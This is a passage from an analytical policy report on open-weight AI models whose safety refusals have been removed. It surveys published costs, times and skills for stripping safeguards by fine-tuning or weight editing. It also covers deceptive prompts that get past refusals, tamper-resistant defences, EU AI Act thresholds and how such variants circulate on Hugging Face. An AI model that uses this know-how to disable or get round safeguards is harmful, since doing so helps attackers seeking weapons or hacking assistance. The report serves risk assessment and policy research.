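OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but with much less effect. It filtered out hazardous material, especially on biological threats, and cut several biology-related collections by about half. To see whether this mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest.

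This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the training data on a subject is very different from removing all of it. A student who reads 50 textbooks instead of 100 will still learn most of what the books have in common. A model may need little exposure to learn something. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally contained a few French words.

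The comparison provides little evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous material, because it was designed to test the effect of halving the biology data, and because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. A better test would have compared gpt-oss with a copy trained on the full data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their models, but this would have required pretraining a second large model.

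Wallace and colleagues take the result as a tentative sign that an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That is plausible for ordinary biology, which the model seems to have learned already. It is less convincing for the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed completely. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring those documents might add more than their reinforcement learning did, but they did not test this. Their biology variant therefore shows more about the skills training could reveal in gpt-oss than about the new ones it could teach.

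### Teaching a model what its developers removed

Maiwald and colleagues ran this kind of test, though on protein models. These models learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as language models learn patterns in text. Biologists use them, for example, to predict how mutations will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without data on viral proteins. The models trained without viral data were worse at predicting viral proteins but almost unchanged on others, and the difference grew with model size.

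Training the filtered protein models on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of no more than about $80 for the largest model. Since supplying missing data was this cheap, a low price is poor evidence that a skill was latent. The amount of training data needed is a better guide. The protein models recovered within about 1.4 billion units of sequence, whereas a single example could unlock a password-locked model's programming ability. That difference is very large, although the two kinds of model are too different for an exact comparison.

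In another experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's performance before any such training. The training may have revealed a latent ability with viral proteins, or it may have taught the model something general about mutations that also applies to viruses. Improvement after training on another subject is therefore weaker evidence of a latent ability when the two subjects are closely related. The unfiltered model kept a clear lead when given the same training, so the viral data had contributed something that the non-viral data could not replace.

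The costs don't include finding suitable sequences, although most of the relevant ones are public. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the risk of harm. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the missing data. They are somewhat encouraged that their models became good at modelling a family of viruses only after training on data from that family.

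Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, is a case outside the laboratory. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data, then published the weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black and others showed in 2025 that training Evo 2 on excluded viral genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers had included those genomes from the start, so we can't tell how much of the missing ability the retraining restored.

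## How much skill, money and computing does the conversion take?

Adding back what filtering had kept out of a protein model cost at most about $80 in computing, not counting the work of finding suitable data. Most published prices for removing refusals are also incomplete, covering the rent of a computer chip for one successful run but not the operator's skill, the failed attempts or the machine needed to run the resulting model. These omissions matter because the skill, money and computing required determine how many people could make a variant themselves rather than wait for someone else to publish one.

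### Published costs since 2023

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported one of the early prices for the conversion, less than $200 using one graphics chip. The original, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, refused 744 of 783 harmful questions. The fine-tuned variant refused five, and its scores on two general tests were a point higher than the original's.

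Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) put the cost of removing refusals from Llama 3, the next generation of the same family, at under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The 8-billion-parameter version cost under $0.50, or nothing on a free online service. The $2.50 is not directly comparable with the earlier $200, because it covers only chip rental for a single run, while the $200 also paid for training examples and covered conversions of several models. Chip time is a better guide to the trend. *Badllama 3* estimates that the conversion took hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

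Two tests from 2026 show how the skill required can vary. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that an expert cut refusals by Moonshot AI's open-weight model from 100% to 5% in about ten hours for under $500. In May 2026 the Financial Times used software that anyone can download to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

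| Date | Original | Result | Money | Time | Skill assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | Refusals fell from 95% to 0.6% | Under $200, including training examples and other conversions | Not given | Researchers who know how to fine-tune models |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | Safety training removed | Under $0.50 | 5 minutes | The same |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | Safety training removed | Under $2.50 | 45 minutes | The same |
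| August 2025 | gpt-oss, larger version | Refusals near 0%, plus training in biology or hacking | Seven figures (the attacker's assumed budget) | Not given | A strong technical team with specialist data |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Refusals fell from 100% to 5% | Reportedly under $500 | About 10 hours | An expert |
| May 2026 | Llama 3.3 | Answered questions that the original refused | Not given | Under 10 minutes | Journalists with ready-made software |

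The gpt-oss figure is for a different task. Wallace and colleagues were describing what a rich attacker might spend to make the model more capable, and removing its refusals was an easier part of that work.

The Financial Times result is the least precise in the table because the newspaper did not say which computer it used or how often the model still refused afterwards. One test question asked for the lethal dose of a poison. Toxicology references contain that kind of fact, so the answer shows that the altered model would respond to such a question, but not that it would be useful to a poisoner. The test is still good evidence about the skill required. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that stripping a model used to require a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person.

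That ease depends on the few people who write the software. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the program the newspaper used, said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If a new model has an unusual design, ordinary users may have to wait until someone like him adapts the program, but then they all benefit from that work.

Converting very large models still seems to take more effort, judging by the Kimi figures. Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as the larger Llama 3 model in the table, and the conversion cost up to 200 times as much. That ratio is very rough, because both prices are upper limits from different teams using different methods. The $500 seems unlikely to include the expert's pay, which would be $1,000 for ten hours of work at an assumed $100 an hour.

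### Expert data and checking

Writing training examples to strip refusals takes very little specialist knowledge, because the model only has to stop declining. Lermen and colleagues had another AI model write their examples. Domain training takes much more knowledge, because the people assembling the material for a biology variant need to know which skills the model lacks and what a correct answer looks like. For the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, creating the biology material cost more than 2,000 times what the computing to train on it might cost.

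Whoever makes a variant also has to check whether the conversion worked. The cheapest method is to count answers that contain stock refusal phrases. Young compared this method with an AI judge on 42 stripped models. The two agreed on average but differed by 7 percentage points for a typical model, with neither consistently higher. He also mentions an unreviewed comparison in which counting phrases found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts, while an AI judge found more than 33.

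Reading the answers is more reliable but slow. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 responses from their largest variant. At one minute each, that would take almost 15 hours, longer than the Kimi conversion.

The same procedure can produce quite different variants, so someone who wants a good result may have to make several and compare them. Young repeated ten conversions of small models, changing little except the random numbers that guided the search for a good edit. The refusal rate typically changed by about 9 percentage points between the two attempts, and in one case by 25. Damage to the model's abilities is also easy to miss, since Young found no correlation between the stripping software's own estimate of side effects and the ability the models lost.

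None of these checks establishes that the answers are correct. A beginner who strips a model's refusals in ten minutes with free software still has to test its answers, which is especially expensive in biology.

### Running the variant

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. According to Lermen and colleagues, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes of graphics memory at 8 bits per weight. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each lowers this to at least 35 gigabytes but can reduce quality. The table extends these figures to other model sizes. It leaves out the extra memory a model needs while it runs, so the real requirements are higher.

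| Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Chips with 80 gigabytes needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes | 1 |
| 70 billion | 70 gigabytes | 35 gigabytes | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 gigabytes | 500 gigabytes | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion | 2,800 gigabytes | 1,400 gigabytes | 18 |

The last row is the size of Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026. The best graphics cards sold for home computers have about 32 gigabytes of memory, so a private user would need 44 of them just to hold the compressed weights. Keeping most of the weights on ordinary disks and loading them as needed would also work, but the model would answer very slowly.

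Eighteen chips is a small order for a company that hosts AI models. The prices in *Badllama 3* imply that one chip rents for at most about $3.30 an hour. At that rate, 18 chips cost about $60 an hour, or $525,000 for a year of continuous use. If the host could serve 2,000 subscribers with them, the rent would be about $22 a month per subscriber. Subscribers would not need a powerful computer or need to know how the variant was made.

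An individual can rent the chips too, and a few hours at $60 is affordable. But spreading one model across 18 chips takes more skill than running a small one on a laptop, and renting leaves a customer record with the company that owns the chips. Size therefore keeps a variant like this off private machines, where nobody can see how people use it, but people can still run it on rented chips. The authorities can also approach the host, which can keep logs, add filters or shut the service down, although a host in a permissive country may do none of these things.

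### Is stripping getting harder?

Model developers could in principle make refusals harder to remove. The creator of one recent editing method claims that developers have already done so to some extent, and that older methods increasingly fail on new models. To test this claim, Young studied ten models: an older and a newer one from each of four families, and a fifth pair of smaller models.

Newer models were not consistently harder to strip than their predecessors. With the older methods, the share of refusals the newer model kept ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above. With the recent method, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. None of the four main pairs had a newer model that was harder to strip by every method. The newer model in the smaller pair seemed to be at first, but the difference disappeared for one method when Young repeated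 the edits.

The newer models seemed more resistant partly because they refused more requests to begin with. In three of the five pairs, the newer model refused 13 to 18 percentage points more of the requests before any editing. The results also depended on which requests were tested. In one pair, after editing with the older methods, the newer model refused 49 points more of the requests for malicious code than the older model did, but 7 points fewer of all the others. Testing only the malicious code requests would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only the others.

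With the older methods, only one pair showed an increase clearly larger than the variation between runs, and in that pair the recent method worked about as well on the newer model as on the older one. Young ran most combinations only once, so even this result is provisional. His search was limited, so his results also understate what a determined person could achieve. On two of the newer models, his best variants still refused 14.0% and 10.8% of the requests, while other people's published variants refused 1.4% and 0.7%.

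The newest models may resist a particular conversion method for a while, which would delay a beginner who has only one program. There is little evidence that they stop people who can choose or improve their methods.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make models whose safeguards survive further training, an approach called tamper-resistant training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied it both to refusals and to restricting knowledge about weapons. The paper claimed its method was the first to withstand the wide range of attacks the method's developers tried, and presented this as evidence that progress was possible.

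Later defences have also worked well against the attacks they were designed for. Young describes one that cut the success rate of a refusal-removing edit on a small Llama model from 53% to 10%, and another that cut the success rate of a different attack from 89% to 18%.

Defences do much worse against attacks they were not built for. Young cites a test of defences against further training in which the attacker instead edited the weights directly and kept the best of many attempts. The attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on a model with no defence. He also cites research showing that small changes to an attack's setup can reverse a claim that a safeguard is durable. An attacker needs only one modification that works, so defenders have to stop every kind, including those invented after the release. An attacker can also practise on a private copy for as long as they like,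 and the developer cannot update that copy when someone finds a weakness.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for more investment in such safeguards but describes them as early-stage and technically demanding. Google told the Financial Times that stripping refusals by direct editing is a known technical challenge for all open models. Doubling the cost of the cheapest conversions from $2.50 to $5 would make no practical difference. A useful defence would have to make the conversion take months instead of minutes, or make it impossible for people who rely on ready-made software.

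In one defence Young describes, the developer trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous questions once an attacker has removed its refusals. Making a variant is no harder than before, but checking its answers is much harder. A beginner probably would not notice the errors, though an expert might. This makes the idea promising, but it depends on the false answers being convincing and on nobody finding an easy way to restore the true ones. It could also mislead a security researcher who has a good reason to use a stripped model.

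### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

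If the modifier doesn't know how much computing was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, they should use a third of a fixed number of calculations as the threshold, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. That number is 10^25 if the original belongs to the most capable class, which the law calls models with systemic risk, and 10^23 if it doesn't.

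Stripping a model's refusals takes far less computing than even the lower threshold. The chip in *Badllama 3* can do at most about 3 × 10^14 calculations a second, so the 45-minute conversion used no more than about 8 × 10^17. The lower threshold, a third of 10^23, is 40,000 times as much, and the higher one, a third of 10^25, is 4 million times as much. At the same rental price, reaching them would cost at least $100,000 and $10 million. An attacker with the seven-figure budget assumed in the gpt-oss study would probably stay below the higher threshold.

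The European Commission chose a high threshold so that most people who adapt a model would not take on a provider's duties. Its *General FAQ* describes this as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Lowering the threshold would not single out the dangerous cases, because ordinary fine-tuning often uses at least as much computing as stripping refusals does. A threshold low enough to cover a 45-minute conversion would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model to take notes.

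Modifiers who cross the threshold have lighter duties than the original developer, because they have to document only their own changes and the new training data. But if the original is a model with systemic risk, the new provider must meet all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The rule does not apply to the original developer's later changes, because the European Commission (2025) treats everything a developer does to its model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's life. Under the Act, placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, even if the model is free, so a person who removes a model's refusals at home and keeps the result would not become a provider.

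The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing providers' duties, including through fines. It gave providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

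It is less clear whether someone who publishes a stripped variant could become a provider without reaching the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) stresses that the Commission will judge case by case whether a change is significant. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, however little computing it took. The Commission's FAQ weakens that argument by saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark, but it also says that each case will need its own assessment.

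The Act addresses stripping indirectly, through its rules for the original model. A developer cannot escape the systemic-risk class by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The classification therefore depends on what the model can do, and removing its refusals would not move it into a higher class. This approach puts the responsibility on the developer, the only company that can still decide whether to publish the weights, but places no duties on the person who later removes the safeguards.

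### Why computing is a poor measure of added hazard

The amount of computing used to train a model from scratch is a reasonable clue to its abilities, because developers generally need more computing to build a more capable model. It is a much weaker clue to the effect of a modification, which starts from weights that already contain most of the ability. Forty-five minutes of chip time can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. A company could use 40,000 times as much computing to teach the same model to write in a minority language without making it more dangerous.

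Even among hostile modifications, the amount of computing used doesn't show how dangerous the result is. OpenAI's training raised gpt-oss's scores much more in biology than in hacking, partly because the original model had refused some of the biology questions. Training on a small set of documents that supplies the one fact an attacker was missing could add more danger than a year of practice on easy puzzles, while using far less computing.

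The figure also changes as methods improve. If the estimates in *Badllama 3* are right, the computing needed to strip a model's refusals fell by a factor of hundreds or more between 2022 and 2024, while the result stayed much the same. This drop did not make a 2024 variant any less dangerous. If anything, it increased the hazard, because more people could make one.

People who want a converted model may not need to do the computing themselves. The conversion in *Badllama 3* produces a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its refusals immediately.

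## What does a ready-made variant add when the original weights are public?

Someone who downloads a file like that, or a complete variant, doesn't have to do the conversion. That saving looks trivial when the original weights are public and stripping them takes a few minutes and a few dollars. The stripping software is free, and other people's stripped copies are already in circulation. If one copy disappeared, a person who wanted it could download another or make one the same afternoon.

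Some users don't need a variant at all. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. A deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, and another trick that leaves the weights alone worked 92% of the time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the model complied with every harmful request once its refusals were gone. If these figures come from the same set of requests, the stripped version gave someone who already knew the second trick only 8 more answers in every 100. (Fasano and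 colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so they have an interest in showing that a rival's safeguards are weak.)

Lying about one's purpose takes even less skill. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 17% of requests that declared a harmful purpose and with 42% of the same requests when they were presented as research.

### Who still gains

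This argument works best for people who are determined and know what to look for. Stokel-Walker accepts that such people could strip a model's refusals themselves, but sees giving the stripped model to everyone as different. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told him that free distribution is "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

The number of people who lack the skill to strip a model is probably falling. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. When a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails, another recommended a stripping program. A finished variant is more help to someone without such contacts, who might never hear of the program or might give up at the first error message.

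A finished variant may also be better than one a beginner would make, as some published variants were better than Young's own. Anyone who downloads a finished variant benefits from its maker's experience and failed attempts.

The people who gain most from a ready-made variant may be those who can't run the model themselves. Tom's Hardware points out that a stripped GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable speed, so free weights are of little use to someone with an ordinary computer. A start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells access to a stripped model built on GLM-5.3, which customers can use through a web browser or from their own programs. Gizmodo reports that the company was founded in 2025 and launched the model around the beginning of September 2026. According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026),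 the company runs the model itself and does not offer the modified weights for download.

For these customers, the relevant comparison is with other hosted services. Z.ai also sells access to the original GLM-5.3, so a customer could try deceptive prompts there, but would face some refusals and might lose the account. The stripped service requires no deception. However, its operator can see what customers ask and can cut them off, which nobody can do to a person running a downloaded copy. SC Media reports that the company lets customers set their own limits and is working on preventing violence. The added hazard will depend heavily on whether the service screens its customers, and at launch it did not yet have robust identity checks.

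### How many stripped models are in circulation

Most counts come from Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download AI models. WXXI News counted over 6,000 abliterated models there in May 2026. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 for July, but he also included models with either of two other labels, so the two counts don't show how many models people added in between.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already found 8,608 models by September 2025 because it searched for 18 terms, including "roleplay", so some of those models may have had nothing to do with removing refusals. They came from 1,303 accounts and had at least 43.1 million downloads in total. By comparison, a single ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million.

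Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of the downloads, and models from 20 accounts made up 85.8%. Most of the accounts seemed to belong to individuals or small teams. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which suits a mid-range graphics card, and over half of the entries included files in a format designed for home computers.

According to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of the Financial Times investigation, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann said that people had used his stripping program to make more than 3,500 variants, with over 13 million downloads in total, or about 3,700 each on average. Weidmann has an obvious interest in his program's popularity, but the download figure is plausible next to the 43.1 million from the year before.

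These download figures may be much higher or much lower than the number of people who use stripped models. Hugging Face records downloads for each model's page but does not publish how many different people made them. Someone who loads the same variant onto a newly rented computer every day could add 365 downloads in a year, while a hosting company could download a variant once and serve 2,000 customers with it.

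Judging by the file formats, many downloads may not come from people at home. Compressed versions, the easiest to run on a small computer, made up 47.5% of the entries in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* but only 10.1% of the downloads. Servers that repeatedly load full-size models would produce this pattern, but so would hobbyists with good graphics cards.

### Evidence of misuse

Download counts also don't measure harm, because they include people who use the model harmlessly, such as novelists, as well as people who want to build a bomb. Most known cases of criminals or extremists using refusal-stripped models are anecdotes, such as the man in the pro-ISIS chat room who claimed he had used one to research a bombing.

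Misuse of closed models is much better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could investigate them because the people involved used Claude through its own service. No company can see as much of what people do with a downloaded model, so the shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

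The scarcity of known cases is still some evidence that stripped models are uncommon in serious crimes, since police who seize computers after attacks would eventually find more of them if they were common. But prosecutions often concern events from months or years earlier, and the number of stripped models grew quickly only recently. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI was of practical help, linked to over 70 deaths. The total covers all AI tools, so it doesn't show how many attackers used a stripped model. WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails, so some attackers evidently didn't need one.

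A stripped model can also be useful to a criminal who has access to a better one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a demonstration in which researchers got basic malicious code from an uncensored model, then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. The weaker model supplied only the part that the stronger one would have refused. Because the weaker model is worse at programming, comparing the two models' scores would not show what it adds.

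### What Hugging Face removes

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy does not clearly ban stripped models, since someone may remove a model's refusals without intending those uses. According to a ConductAtlas summary, people must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything, and Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts. The platform may also act case by case against models that break no specific rule, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for doing so.

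In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive hacking. The same account kept another stripped GLM-5.3 online, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts continued to offer models openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

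A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to a file of weights. Two refusal-stripped copies of GLM-5.3 may be equally good at hacking even if only one has hacking in its title. If the platform acts mainly on titles, uploaders can keep their models online by giving them blander titles.

A stricter policy could reduce circulation quite quickly, because a few accounts supply so many of the downloads. Other people could re-upload the files on the same platform or elsewhere, and Weidmann told WXXI News that he is working to keep his program available if platforms start removing stripped models. But even an incomplete ban would make variants harder to find for the people who gain most from them, those who don't know how to make their own.

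### Is the information online anyway?

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot tested the common objection that a stripped model only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine. For each request, it had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much further the model's answer went. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. According to Tech Against Terrorism, nine of them gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

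"At least one" is an easy threshold to meet, because the pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses, or about 90 per model, and a model that went beyond the search results once counts the same as one that did so 50 times. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. The comparison also depends on how well the agent searched, since an expert with a university library and a week to search might find more. Even an answer that improves on a web search may not be enough to succeed in practice, as the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found.

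The pilot is therefore decent evidence that some models offer more than a quick search, but not that refusal-stripped variants are responsible. Only two of the 27 models were stripped, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safeguards, and they gave these answers after a single request, without any argument or jailbreak. The result weakens the claim that everything is online anyway and strengthens the claim that the variant adds little to the original.

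A ready-made variant adds reliability, which matters to someone who needs help with a whole project. Someone who needs only one fact might get it from the original model or a search engine.

### A variant that someone has trained for a dangerous field

A ready-made variant adds more when it has had domain training, because that training can be expensive to repeat. OpenAI published gpt-oss but kept private the weights of the biology and hacking variants it had made from it. Wallace and colleagues also described the training only in outline, to avoid helping anyone copy it. Anyone else who wants the biology variant would have to assemble the specialist material and pay for the training again.

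If somebody leaked that variant, the recipients would save far more than the few dollars they save with a ready-made stripped model. They would also have a smaller chance of finding an equivalent elsewhere, and that chance mattered most in the invented example with 1,000 people.

The cost of training is a poor guide to how much a leak would help an attacker, though. OpenAI's training added little beyond what an attacker could get cheaply by removing the original model's refusals and connecting it to a web browser. A leak would matter more if the training had taught the model something from rare or secret material, because an attacker couldn't get that by removing the original's refusals.

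A variant's label doesn't prove that it received such training. The makers of one GLM-5.3 variant on Hugging Face say it was built for offensive hacking and claim it has produced working malware in tests. But the original GLM-5.3 is already good at hacking, so showing that the makers added any skill would require comparing their variant with a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed and no other training.

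### The moving baseline

Stripped models become more capable as new originals are released. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, to be similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) rated the model higher, comparing its ability to carry out tasks by itself to that of the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at roughly half the running cost.

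GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave several models 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program. GLM-5.2 completed none and GLM-5.3 completed four. Four successes are too few for a precise comparison, but a larger test also suggests that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. It produced complete attacks on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders a few months earlier because of its risks, produced 56.

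Suppose someone strips the refusals from GLM-5.3 and publishes the result. That person can correctly say that the weights were already public and the variant adds little. Z.ai can say that the model it published usually refuses harmful requests. If each is judged only on their own step, neither is responsible for the new hacking skill the public has gained, even though anyone who runs the stripped copy can use it.

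This is why Wallace and colleagues want developers to also consider absolute risk, meaning how much harm a model could do regardless of what else is available. They caution that a series of releases could push open-weight models to "high or critical levels" without any single release making a clear jump. They also think that even small open-weight models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. A private user could run such a small model at home, whereas a stripped GLM-5.3 now needs more computing power than most people's machines have.

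Absolute risk is more useful for deciding whether to publish an original model than for judging one more refusal-stripped copy of it. Before release, the developer can still keep the dangerous skill from the public. Once the weights and several stripped copies are in circulation, deleting one of those copies hardly lowers the total risk, however high it is.

### The case for letting defenders have them

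Defenders can lower the risk by repairing the flaws that a hacking model would exploit. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Each flaw they repaired before August left one fewer for users of a stripped GLM-5.3 to exploit. Z.ai gave defenders much less time. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

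Open-weight models are also useful to defenders, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. A company that has just been broken into may not want to send the details to an outside AI service, and it can keep them in-house by running a downloaded model. Refusals can get in the way of this work, for instance when a defender needs to attack a repair to test it. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine", which is roughly what such a defender wants.

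This justifies giving stripped models to defenders, but not necessarily to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking, and a defender who is approved has a stronger tool than most attackers do. Registration is less help to independent researchers and small firms that the companies turn down. Large security teams can usually strip or fine-tune an open-weight model themselves, so the defenders who most need a ready-made variant are those with little AI expertise. Removing variants from public websites would hurt these defenders much as it would hurt unskilled attackers. The operator of a hosted service could tell the two groups apart by checking who its customers are, but someone who publishes the weights cannot.

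## What does a variant add when the original weights are secret?

People have published refusal-stripped copies of GLM-5.3, but nobody can do the same with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, because neither company has released the weights. Free stripping software doesn't work without them. The argument that a variant adds nothing because its misusers could have made it themselves is therefore wrong for almost everyone outside the company that holds the weights.

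The invented example with 1,000 would-be misusers shows how much this matters. With public weights, one more published variant added an expected 55 people, mainly because somebody else would probably have published an equivalent anyway. With secret weights, a variant that escaped onto the internet would equip all 600 people who could run it, about 11 times as many. (For a very large model, the number who could run it would be well below 600.)

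When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can get a variant only if someone steals it, leaks it or lets them use it. What the variant adds depends on how they got it and what else they could have got the same way.

### Protection outside the weights

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products that run on the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with extra classifiers that flag requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. In the chat app, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Mythos 5 has no such classifiers for hacking and biology, and only vetted partners can use it. On tests of writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. Mythos 5 therefore gives far more help with hacking than Fable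 5, even though neither is a variant of the other.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as sharing "identical model weights". The card refers to "more permissive safeguards" for Mythos 5.1 in one place but to no safeguards in another. Mythos 5.1 does retain some trained refusals, since it turned down malicious programming requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic also has a separate "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

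Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.1 would therefore have stolen Mythos 5.1 too. The stolen file's only safeguard would be the model's trained refusals. It would come without classifiers, account checks, staff watching for misuse, or the safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its website. Those instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

OpenAI protects Astra in a similar way. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers outside the model, and later detection of misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals would make a stolen Astra more awkward to use, but they also increase what a stripped copy would add. If stripped copies of both models answered every request in the set, Sol would answer 2.4 times as many as before and Astra almost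 12 times as many.

In an invented example, a model's refusals stop 90% of harmful requests, and filters outside the weights stop 99% of the rest. The table gives the share of harmful requests that still get an answer.

| | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 10% |
| Refusal-stripped variant | 1% | 100% |

Stripping refusals multiplies the share of requests answered by ten whether the filters are on or off, but the increase is less than 1 percentage point with them on and 90 points with them off. A developer can also put filters and logging around a variant, so a criminal might get less from a well-guarded variant than from an original with its filters off. Real filters and refusals may often catch the same requests, in which case removing only one would change less than the table suggests.

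### Four ways to get a variant

The next table shows what people could do with the original and what each kind of variant would add. In the table, the domain-trained variant has also lost its refusals, like OpenAI's biology variant of gpt-oss.

| Route | What the person has with the original | What a refusal-stripped variant adds | What a domain-trained variant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled state group steals weights | The model without filters, and the ability to retrain it | Some hours or days of work saved | Expert data, training and testing that could take much longer to repeat |
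| A group without machine-learning skill steals weights | A model that often refuses, if the group can run it | Reliable answers, unless the group could hire someone to strip the original | Reliable answers, and skills the group could not have trained |
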